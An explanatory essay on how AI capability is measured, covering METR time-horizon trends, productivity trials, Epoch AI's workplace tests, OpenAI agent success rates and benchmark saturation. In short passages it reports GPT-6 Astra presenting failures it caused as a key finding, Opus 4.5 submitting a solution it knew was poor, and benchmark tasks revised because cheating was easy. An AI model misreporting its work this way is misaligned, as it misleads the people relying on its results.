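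There is no good evidence yet that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at different rates, although recent measurements make it less certain that they grow together. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, about a year apart, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. Reliability could be falling behind, but METR fits each model's curve with only two parameters, so better results on very long tasks can by themselves lower the 80% horizon. When METR tried a range of curves, the one that best predicted results on unseen tasks had the same steepness for every model. With that curve, the 80% horizon is always about 0.19 times the 50% horizon, so the two grow at the same rate.

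The choice of curve affects the estimate of how long users would have to wait for more dependable results. If both horizons double every 129 days, the recent rate mentioned earlier, the success rate on tasks that the best models now complete half the time would reach 80% in about 14 months at the ratio measured for Opus 4.6. At a ratio of 0.19, it would take about 10 months.

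## How benchmark gains show up in real work

Unreliable output, missing context and strict reviewers all slow people down, so one direct test of a model's usefulness is to time people at work with and without it. METR did this in early 2025 and reported the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). The models in the trial are long out of date, but it is still a good example of capable models failing to save time.

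### Slower with AI, but feeling faster

In a study by METR, sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. A typical task took about two hours. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

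The jobs took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to shorten the jobs by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence.

A simple calculation shows how a fairly capable model can slow someone down. Suppose a developer spends c minutes writing instructions, waiting and checking the result. The AI's work is usable with probability s, and otherwise the developer does the whole job by hand in T minutes. Then on average

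time with AI = c + (1 − s) × T

and AI saves time only if c is less than s × T. Take a two-hour job with an hour of overhead. If the AI's work is usable 40% of the time, the job takes 132 minutes, which is 10% longer than by hand. At 80%, it takes 84 minutes, a saving of 30%. The break-even point is 50%, so a model could improve a lot on a benchmark without saving this developer any time, and then quickly become worth using.

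The trial was small, and about half of the developers had never used Cursor before. It also tested AI where it had the least to offer, because the developers already knew their projects well. Newcomers can take many times as long on the same job, so the result is a poor guide to how much AI would help a beginner or someone working on an unfamiliar project.

### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

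METR started a follow-up later in 2025. In the raw data, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

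The main problem was that developers had come to rely on AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without it. Others joined but held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR's February update reported that 30% to 50% of the developers had held back some tasks for this reason.

Leaving out jobs that AI would speed up can hide most of a real gain. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour jobs, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. AI would save 25% of the total time. If the developer leaves four of the five faster jobs out of the measurement, the saving on the remaining six is only about 8%.

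Developers had also begun running several agents at once, which makes the time per job misleading. If three jobs take an hour each by hand, and a developer with three agents finishes them all in 90 minutes, each job takes 50% longer from start to finish, but the developer finishes the work in half the time.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids both problems. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

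Participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't choose which jobs to submit. But the design compares two models and leaves out working without AI, so it can't replace the original trial. It also covers only one task, where a computer can measure success as a running time. The speed-up could be much smaller for work that is harder to check.

### How models did on Epoch AI's own work

Another approach is to give a model an employee's work and mark the result as an employer would. Epoch AI has done this with jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The staff mark each result against a rubric, a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the job over to the model.

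The first round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on their successors and four other models. The two successors roughly tie for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, but on the staff's tasks Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

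A 17-point gap between models that tie on an index is large, but it comes from only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of about 25 points across tasks, the standard error would be 7.5 points. The gap would then be a little over twice the standard error, so it would probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain. The tasks also come from one research organisation, and a law firm or a software company might rank the two models differently.

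No model met the employee standard on any task in November, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. An average of 82% can be further from the standard than it looks, because one serious fault is enough to send work back. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but success may still stay near zero for a while and then rise quickly, as it did in Trinh and colleagues' tests of whether models ask for missing details.

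*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives examples of what goes wrong. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's house style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

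An automated grader can easily miss both mistakes, since the experiment ran and the chart presumably contained the data. In November, Hong found similar weaknesses in research tasks. Models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to find and fix these faults on their own.

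Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the test useful, but the average score can then stay flat while models take over more of the work.

### Which tasks OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI has much more data because its researchers give agents work all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October 2026, agents finished an estimated 46% of them without help, up from 23% in March.

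That is a shift of 1.05 in log-odds over seven months, three times the 0.35 rise in the best SWE-bench Verified score over the six months before February. A reader who judged the field by that benchmark would have thought progress was slowing, when the agents' success rate at OpenAI was about to double.

The success rate varied a lot with the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The overall success rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. If these were the only two types of work, raising the share of monitoring tasks from 30% to 50% would lift the overall rate from 41% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

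Such a change probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If inference code is the hardest type of work, October's agents would have scored 25% even with no other tasks, still above March's average for all tasks. People may also have given better agents harder tasks, which could hide some progress. Better scaffolds or instructions, however, could account for some of the gain.

OpenAI's spending suggests that its agents are useful, though the company is reporting on its own products. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI actually pays less than this, because running its own models costs it less than the list price.

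### A large gap in level, a smaller one in pace

The commentator Ramez Naam compared such figures with METR's time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to find the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time in the companies' own work. Naam then estimated what METR's chart would imply for the same models, based on their scores on Epoch AI's index. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the lengths, and multiplying them by Naam's ratios gives the benchmark estimates:

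| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in the company's own work | 16 min (adjusted) | 9 min |
| 80% horizon implied by METR's chart | about 9 hours | about 6 hours |
| Ratio | 33 | 41 |

Naam concludes that charts like METR's badly mislead people about what AI can do at work. There is a real gap between benchmark results and performance at work, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. But a ratio of 33 probably exaggerates the gap, for two reasons.

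First, some of the tasks people give agents may be impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind the task is wrong. If 15% were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. METR tries to remove such tasks, but an employer can't. Naam responds to this objection and others, but it is still a serious one.

Second, the two sets of task lengths may be based on different people's working time. METR times skilled newcomers to a project. If OpenAI's lengths refer to its own staff, the 16 minutes would be much longer on METR's scale. In METR's small test with its own code, newcomers needed about 80 minutes more than maintainers. Adding that to the 16 minutes gives 96, and the ratio drops from 33 to between 5 and 6. This conversion is very rough, but it shows how much of the gap could come from whose working time is used.

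How fast agents improve is a separate question from how well they perform. If the success curve is about as steep as METR's (β between 0.6 and 1), OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% means that its agents' 50% horizon became three to six times longer in seven months. That is about what METR's benchmark trend predicts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, gives a doubling time of about 110 days, which makes the horizon nearly four times longer over the same period.

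Naam also disagrees about the pace, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart predicts. Impossible tasks could explain part of this, because they limit the success rate, as faulty tests do on a benchmark. The 50% figures are further from that limit, so they are probably a better guide to the pace, though OpenAI's task lengths and success rates are both estimates.

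Comparable evidence from Anthropic is mostly secret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives METR's main conclusions about faster progress there, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Rewriting half a million lines in 11 days

Benchmarks can also make models look less useful than they are. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days.

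SWE-bench Verified gives no reason to expect this. Even its one-to-four-hour tasks change only about 50 lines on average, so a perfect score would show that a model can make hundreds of small, separate repairs. Agents also work on the benchmark without human help, whereas Bun's engineer could step in when the work went wrong.

The port had unusually complete instructions because the old program already defined what the new one should do. When a detail was unclear, an agent could read the Zig code or run it and look at the result. Short requests are so difficult because they leave out context, and here the old code supplied most of it. Agents can also port many parts of a program at the same time.

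The existing tests mattered just as much. Bun's tests are largely written in JavaScript and TypeScript, the languages that Bun runs, so most of them can check a Rust version as easily as a Zig one. Suppose agents translate 1,000 functions and get 98% of them right the first time. Without tests, 20 faulty functions stay in the program, and nobody knows which they are. If the tests expose 95% of the faults and the agents fix those, only one is left. So an agent that regularly makes mistakes can still produce a reliable program if the tests are good.

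The same tests make the port weaker evidence about other work. They took people years to write, and a new product doesn't start with a comparable set. The port can still have faults that the tests miss, and Rust code that behaves correctly may still be hard to maintain. Porting a program also doesn't require most of the decisions about what it should do. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner's account isn't independent.

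GitHub also rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

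That estimate has no control group, and companies are more likely to write about rewrites that succeed than ones they abandon. We therefore can't reliably infer from these projects how often agents succeed at such work, but they are good evidence that agents can do it, which a benchmark of small repairs can't provide.

### Work that calls for judgement

METR's November update covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. METR used 222 of its earlier tasks, added 36 harder ones in 12 categories, and included a separate set of 75 tasks in which models had to reproduce existing programs. These numbers come from a Russian news report, *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026). In programming and optimisation, METR often couldn't find experts who could beat the best models.

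The results were worse when the work called for judgement. In one task, models had to design new evaluations to help METR study AI. METR's researchers scored the proposals and found none useful enough to include in the report. The models tended to propose familiar tests with answers a program could check, even when the instructions specifically asked for something else.

METR rated Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So a design can be roughly acceptable without being one METR wants to use.

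Models also graded evaluations that other models had designed. Their grades agreed fairly well with the researchers' when the designer was a weaker model, but were too high when it was equally strong or stronger. Opus 5.5, for instance, scored some of GPT-6 Astra's designs 0.2 higher on average than a human expert did, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a problem for benchmarks that use an AI grader. If the grader stays the same while the models improve, its grades may become increasingly inflated and make progress look faster than it is.

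In a third task, METR compared models with experts at scoring critiques of philosophical arguments. The best models did better than METR's estimate for experts who had five minutes per critique, but no public model matched experts who had 15 minutes. The models' judgement is therefore useful, but somewhat worse than that of an expert with time to think.

These results are less precise than METR's for programming, because there are few judgement tasks and the marks depend on a small number of people. Antipov reports that for 31 of the 36 new tasks, experts estimated how long a person would need, because timing people on work that can take hundreds of hours was too expensive. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

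### Why fast, checkable feedback may matter

One explanation for this pattern is that models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can quickly tell good work from bad. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and a program can provide one by running code, checking a proof or timing a script. If each check takes one minute, a single computer can do 43,200 in a 30-day month. A research idea that can only be judged by a month-long experiment gets one result in that time, and people may still disagree about what it means.

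Feedback also helps after training. The agents that ported Bun could run the tests, see what failed and correct it. An agent that proposes a research direction has nothing similar to run, so its first mistake can go uncorrected. In GPT-6 Astra's faulty pilot experiment, for example, the output limit was too low, but there was no failing test to reveal the problem.

Third, work that a computer can check is easy to turn into a benchmark, so most benchmarks measure the kind of work on which models should improve fastest. Naam makes this point about METR's tasks and credits METR with trying to correct the bias. Even perfectly accurate coding benchmarks would therefore be a biased sample of what people do at work.

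The explanation fits most of the evidence, but not all. OpenAI's agents succeeded on only a quarter of the inference code tasks, even though inference code can be run and timed. A fast check evidently isn't enough when the work is difficult in other ways, such as when new code has to fit into a large existing system. The tasks in these studies also differ in length, novelty and how much context is missing, so nobody has isolated the effect of feedback. A cleaner experiment would give agents the same tasks with and without a way to check their work.

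Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that models are worse at work that is hard to check, but are not improving slowly at it. On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Another benchmark compares models' scores for conceptual arguments with experts' scores. Todd extends its trend since 2023 and expects models to match the experts in the first half of 2028. Todd also argues that tasks differ in how easily they can be checked, that slow or expensive feedback still works for training, and that skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over to others.

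That is a good reply to anyone who treats a low score on judgement as a permanent limit. It is weaker evidence of how fast judgement is improving, because these are also benchmarks, and somebody had to find a way to score them. Todd also acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. METR's results for designing evaluations fit either view. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is real progress, but two verbal ratings can't show how fast it is.

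## Comparing one model generation with the next

A model's benchmark score reflects both its ability and the test's faults. Comparing successive models on the same test can still show how fast models are improving, as long as those faults affect every generation's score equally.

### Constant errors and growing errors

Let a model's true horizon be the length of task it completes half the time in the work we care about. A benchmark may give a longer or shorter figure:

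log2(measured horizon) = log2(true horizon) + b

Here b is the error, counted in doublings. If b is 3, the measured horizon is eight times too long (2 × 2 × 2). A model with a true horizon of one hour is measured at eight hours, and a successor with a true horizon of two hours is measured at 16. Both figures are far too high, but the measured gain of one doubling is correct, and so is the doubling time.

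If b instead grows by d doublings a year, the drift adds directly to the slope:

measured doublings a year = true doublings a year + d

Suppose the measured horizon doubles three times a year, or every 4 months, and drift (d) accounts for 0.5 of those yearly doublings. The true horizon then doubles 2.5 times a year, or every 4.8 months. After two years, the measured horizon has grown 64-fold and the true one 32-fold. Drift can also be negative. If d were −0.5, the true horizon would double about every 3.4 months, and the benchmark would understate progress.

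A positive drift means the gap between benchmark results and real work keeps widening. If the drift is half a doubling a year, the gap widens by only 41% a year, which is easy to miss. But if half of the three doublings measured each year were spurious, the gap would grow 64-fold in four years, and people using the models would surely notice. The slower rise in maintainers' acceptance may indicate some drift, though the evidence for it is weak.

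The equation leaves out random measurement error, which is the main reason to look at more than two models. Suppose each measured horizon has a typical error of one doubling. Two models released four months apart should differ by one doubling, but the typical error of that difference is 1.4 doublings, so the newer model would look worse about one time in four. Models released two years apart should differ by six doublings, with the same error of 1.4. That puts the doubling time between roughly 3.2 and 5.2 months, an imprecise estimate that still clearly shows improvement.

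Leaving out one model at a time shows whether a trend depends on one lucky result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applied this check to the 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, which had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. But this check can't detect drift, because drift affects the whole series.

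### Where drift could come from

One likely source of drift is training aimed at the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Rein acknowledged on AXRP that AI developers concentrate on software, so METR's results may overstate what models can do elsewhere. Better results on self-contained programming jobs are real progress for someone who wants such jobs done, but they may be drift for someone forecasting progress in office work in general.

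*METR Time Horizons* considers whether this focus on coding explains why METR's doubling time fell from about 7 months to 3.5. It notes that Epoch AI's index, which covers many kinds of benchmark, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. This is decent evidence that the speed-up isn't limited to coding. But the index is also made up of benchmarks, so training aimed at benchmarks in general could still have contributed.

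Leaked answers cause drift if each generation has seen more of them than the last. A one-time leak causes a single jump, which affects the trend less in a long series. A jump of one doubling adds 0.25 doublings a year to a trend measured over four years, but 2 a year to one measured over six months.

Larger budgets and better scaffolds can also raise scores over time. Unlike training data, they are under the tester's control.

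### What to hold fixed

The comparison is cleanest when testers give both models the same tasks, scoring rules, scaffold and token budget, and put the same effort into prompting them. A token budget limits how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model may use. If the tasks have to change, testers can run older models on the new set, as METR (2026) did with 14 models in January. They can do the same after changing a scoring rule, such as how to mark attempts that involved cheating.

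Prompting effort is hard to equalise across model generations. Before a full evaluation, METR tries each model on a small practice set, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. If testers get better at this over the years and don't retest older models with the improved methods, their own improvement will account for some of the measured progress.

Using identical software for every model isn't always fair, though. Rein said that GPT-2, released in 2019, fails completely in a modern agent scaffold, so METR had to test it differently. Testers can compare models in the same set-up, which isolates the change in the model, or give each its best set-up, which shows the performance users could get at the time. It is a mistake to switch between these approaches without noticing.

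In an invented example, an older model passes 30% of tasks in an old scaffold and 40% in a new one, while a newer model passes 50% in the old scaffold and 65% in the new one. Comparing the older model in the old scaffold with the newer model in the new one gives a gain of 35 percentage points. The gain is only 20 points when both models use the old scaffold and 25 when both use the new one.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

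Many readers suspected that METR was underrating models by using its own general scaffolds instead of the products that AI companies build for their models. In February, METR (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

METR's simpler scaffold, ReAct, is a loop of taking an action and seeing the result. In Triframe, its more complicated one, an adviser plans before each action, several copies of the model propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so it measured them again with the company's own scaffold. To judge the differences, it recalculated the horizons many times from random resamples of the results:

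| Model | Scaffolds compared | How often the company's scaffold did better |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code and ReAct | 50.7% of resamples |
| GPT-5 | Codex and Triframe | 14.5% of resamples |

In METR's tests, Claude Code and ReAct performed about equally, and Codex seemed to do slightly worse than Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant. METR also found that raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the time horizon of Opus 4.5.

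The transcripts suggest that the products had no advantage because companies design them for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks give the agent nobody to talk to. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway.

METR's versions of the two products were still rough, and METR thinks small changes, such as telling agents not to give up early, could moderately improve the results. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex model might also work better with Codex, though METR doubts it would more than double the time horizon. Better scaffolds therefore probably explain little of the recent trend in time horizons. They mattered far more for GPT-4, whose score on an easier version of SWE-bench rose tenfold with a better scaffold.

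### The token budget

A very small token budget can hide almost all of a model's ability. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) tested agents on building circuit models. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, one model passed 1 of 48 runs. In 26 of those runs, it used up the budget before writing anything to the file, so it submitted the blank template. On two of the tasks, doubling the enforced limit raised the passes from 1 of 8 attempts to 4 of 4.

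This effect becomes drift if testers raise budgets with each generation. If budgets rise tenfold a year and each tenfold rise lengthens the measured horizon by half a doubling, then d is 0.5, as in the worked example above.

AISI's results show that larger token budgets can't explain all the progress, at least in cybersecurity. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, and it measured the 4.7-month doubling time under that limit. In a separate test, it measured how many steps models completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. That is nearly six times as many, whereas raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens added at most 59%.

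A fixed budget can also cause drift, in the opposite direction. A low limit holds back the newest models most, which makes progress look too slow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The effect may be smaller for software tasks, since METR found almost no gain from quadrupling the budget. The safest approach is to test each generation at several budgets and compare the full curves of score against budget.

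### How much of the progress is higher spending

Equal token budgets don't mean equal costs, because prices per token differ. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the best model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as developers used even more computing to get better quality.

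Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how fast scores rose in log-odds, first ignoring the cost of running the benchmark and then holding it constant. They used models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones:

| Benchmark | Data points | Yearly gain in log-odds | Yearly gain at constant cost | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 52% |
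| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 81% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 85% |

Higher spending is associated with about half of the progress on science questions, but only about a fifth on SWE-bench Verified. This may be because reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run, has helped more with coding and mathematics. The coding estimate is very uncertain, with standard errors of 0.57 and 0.33 on the two gains. The science result also depends on which models are included. Among the seven that set records on GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant made no difference.

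The total cost of a task is a misleading guide when comparing time horizons, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* therefore uses an hourly cost, which is the cost of an agent's work divided by the hours a person would need. Using a METR chart, Ord found that hourly costs at each model's cheapest task length ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Hourly costs rose steeply near the longest tasks a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer. On tasks of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour.

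Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that METR's trend comes partly from spending that can't keep rising at the same rate, and expects practical use to fall further and further behind the trend.

Ord's figures are probably too high. METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, and Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower. The method also divides the spending limit per task by the model's horizon, which depends partly on successes at much longer tasks. Suppose two-hour tasks cost $10 and four-hour tasks cost $20. A model with a two-hour horizon may need a $20 limit, because it sometimes solves four-hour tasks. Dividing $20 by two hours gives $10 an hour, when all the work really cost $5 an hour. Rein's account also suggests lower costs, since METR's usual limit of 8 million tokens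 cost at most a tenth of what it would cost to pay an expert to do one of the longer tasks.

Rising costs therefore explain some of the measured progress, but probably not most of it in coding. They may still delay practical use. If a new ability costs ten times what a customer would pay, and its price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the customer must wait 12 to 17 months.

### Never, sometimes and always

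An average score doesn't show whether a new model can do new things or just does the old ones more dependably. Running each task several times with both generations does. Here are invented results for 100 tasks with six attempts each:

| | Newer model never solves | Newer model sometimes solves | Newer model always solves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model never solves | 26 | 16 | 8 | 50 |
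| Older model sometimes solves | 1 | 8 | 11 | 20 |
| Older model always solves | 0 | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 27 | 26 | 47 | 100 |

If "sometimes" means half the attempts on average, the pass rate rises from 40% to 60%. Tasks the older model never solved contribute 16 of those 20 points. Tasks it sometimes solved contribute 5, and slightly worse results on the older model's successes subtract 1.

Another pair of models could show the same rise without any new abilities. If the older model always solved 20 of 100 tasks and solved another 40 half the time, and the newer one always solved all 60, the pass rate would also rise from 40% to 60%. Users would get a much more reliable model, but it still couldn't solve the remaining 40 tasks.

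Old failures are worth retesting because a score of zero doesn't show how close the older model came to solving a task. If a newer model solves the task every time, under the same conditions and without cheating, it is clearly better at that task than the older one. People who use AI at work can retest failures with little effort by saving failed requests, along with the files and a clear standard for success, and trying them on each new model.

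Testing a new model only on tasks an older model failed can exaggerate the improvement. Suppose the older model had a 10% chance of solving each of 20 tasks on any attempt. It would fail all six attempts on about 11 of them, but with six more attempts it would solve about 5 of those 11 at least once. The older model should therefore be rerun alongside the new one. The test should also include tasks the older model solved, because a list of only failures can't show whether the new model has become worse at something.

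A model's name may not identify which version was tested. AISI received a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

### When a benchmark no longer sets an upper limit

If a model solves nearly every task in a test, the results give only a minimum for its time horizon, because testers need failures to set an upper limit. AISI's longest cybersecurity task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. With so few tasks, that result is consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 60% to 100% on tasks of that length, so the model's 50% time horizon could be slightly over 12 hours or many times longer.

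METR's expanded task set was also nearly saturated by February, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit quickly, but couldn't find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests.

METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the existing trend, a little information from Anthropic, and weaknesses it saw in the model's work. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the judgement can't count as new evidence for the trend because METR partly relied on the trend to make it.

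Saturation also makes the slope harder to estimate. Suppose a model's true horizon is 40 hours, but the tests can show only that it is above 16. Plotting it at 16 hours makes progress look slower than it was. Leaving it out can have the same effect, because it is the best model.

AISI's token limit partly solves this problem by making the tasks harder to complete. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps model generations comparable for longer, but the results understate what the newest models can do.

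Open-ended tasks are another way to avoid this problem, because they have no pass mark. In METR's pilot on speeding up a script, for example, a better model could keep improving the result. But the hardware sets a minimum running time, and successive models that got close to it would again appear to stop improving.

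## Measuring progress by the length of tasks

A time horizon has no upper limit, so researchers can use it to compare models released years apart. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is now one of the most quoted pieces of evidence about AI progress. According to *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay by Nathan Witkin in Transformer, the forecasting group AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

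METR chose task length because the time a task takes people strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents often had the skills for each step but had more trouble completing many steps in sequence.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR starts with a set of tasks, which has numbered 228 since January 2026. Of these, 66 are very short, 157 come from a collection of programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks called HCAST, and five come from RE-Bench, where the aim is to optimise a piece of AI research code. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

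Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system for ten hours counts as a ten-hour task if each fix reveals the next problem.

METR then pays skilled people who are new to the task to do it as fast as they can. A task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. This suits a scale based on ratios, since two hours is twice the shorter time and half the longer one. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

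Each model attempts every task several times, and METR uses the results to fit a curve of the model's chance of success against task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%. Some tasks closely resemble each other, so METR sorts the tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

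For the last step, METR takes the models that were the best at their release and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log2(horizon) = a + b × release date

With dates in days, b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b. Here is the calculation for four models, using METR's horizons from January 2026:

| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Measured horizon | Horizon on the fitted line |
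|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 60 min | 74 min |
| o3 | 51 | 121 min | 99 min |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 214 min | 190 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 320 min | 356 min |

The fitted b is 0.0083, which means one doubling about every 120 days. No model falls exactly on the line, and four models are too few for a serious estimate. METR uses the same method with more models.

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons assumes that the horizons grow exponentially. METR tested this assumption on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential curve fit the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. That doesn't establish that the exponential trend will continue, because Moss found four reasonable curves that fit the past data equally well but give different forecasts.

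### How the doubling time fell

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024.

In January 2026, METR revised the tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or cheating was too easy. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then ran 14 of its 33 models again and recalculated the trend:

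| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row hardly changes partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023.

The models were the same in both columns, but the estimates for older models mostly went down and those for newer ones went up. The horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. Calculated from those two models alone, the doubling time falls from 147 days to 116. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but considers them better overall and worth a small change in what the chart measures.

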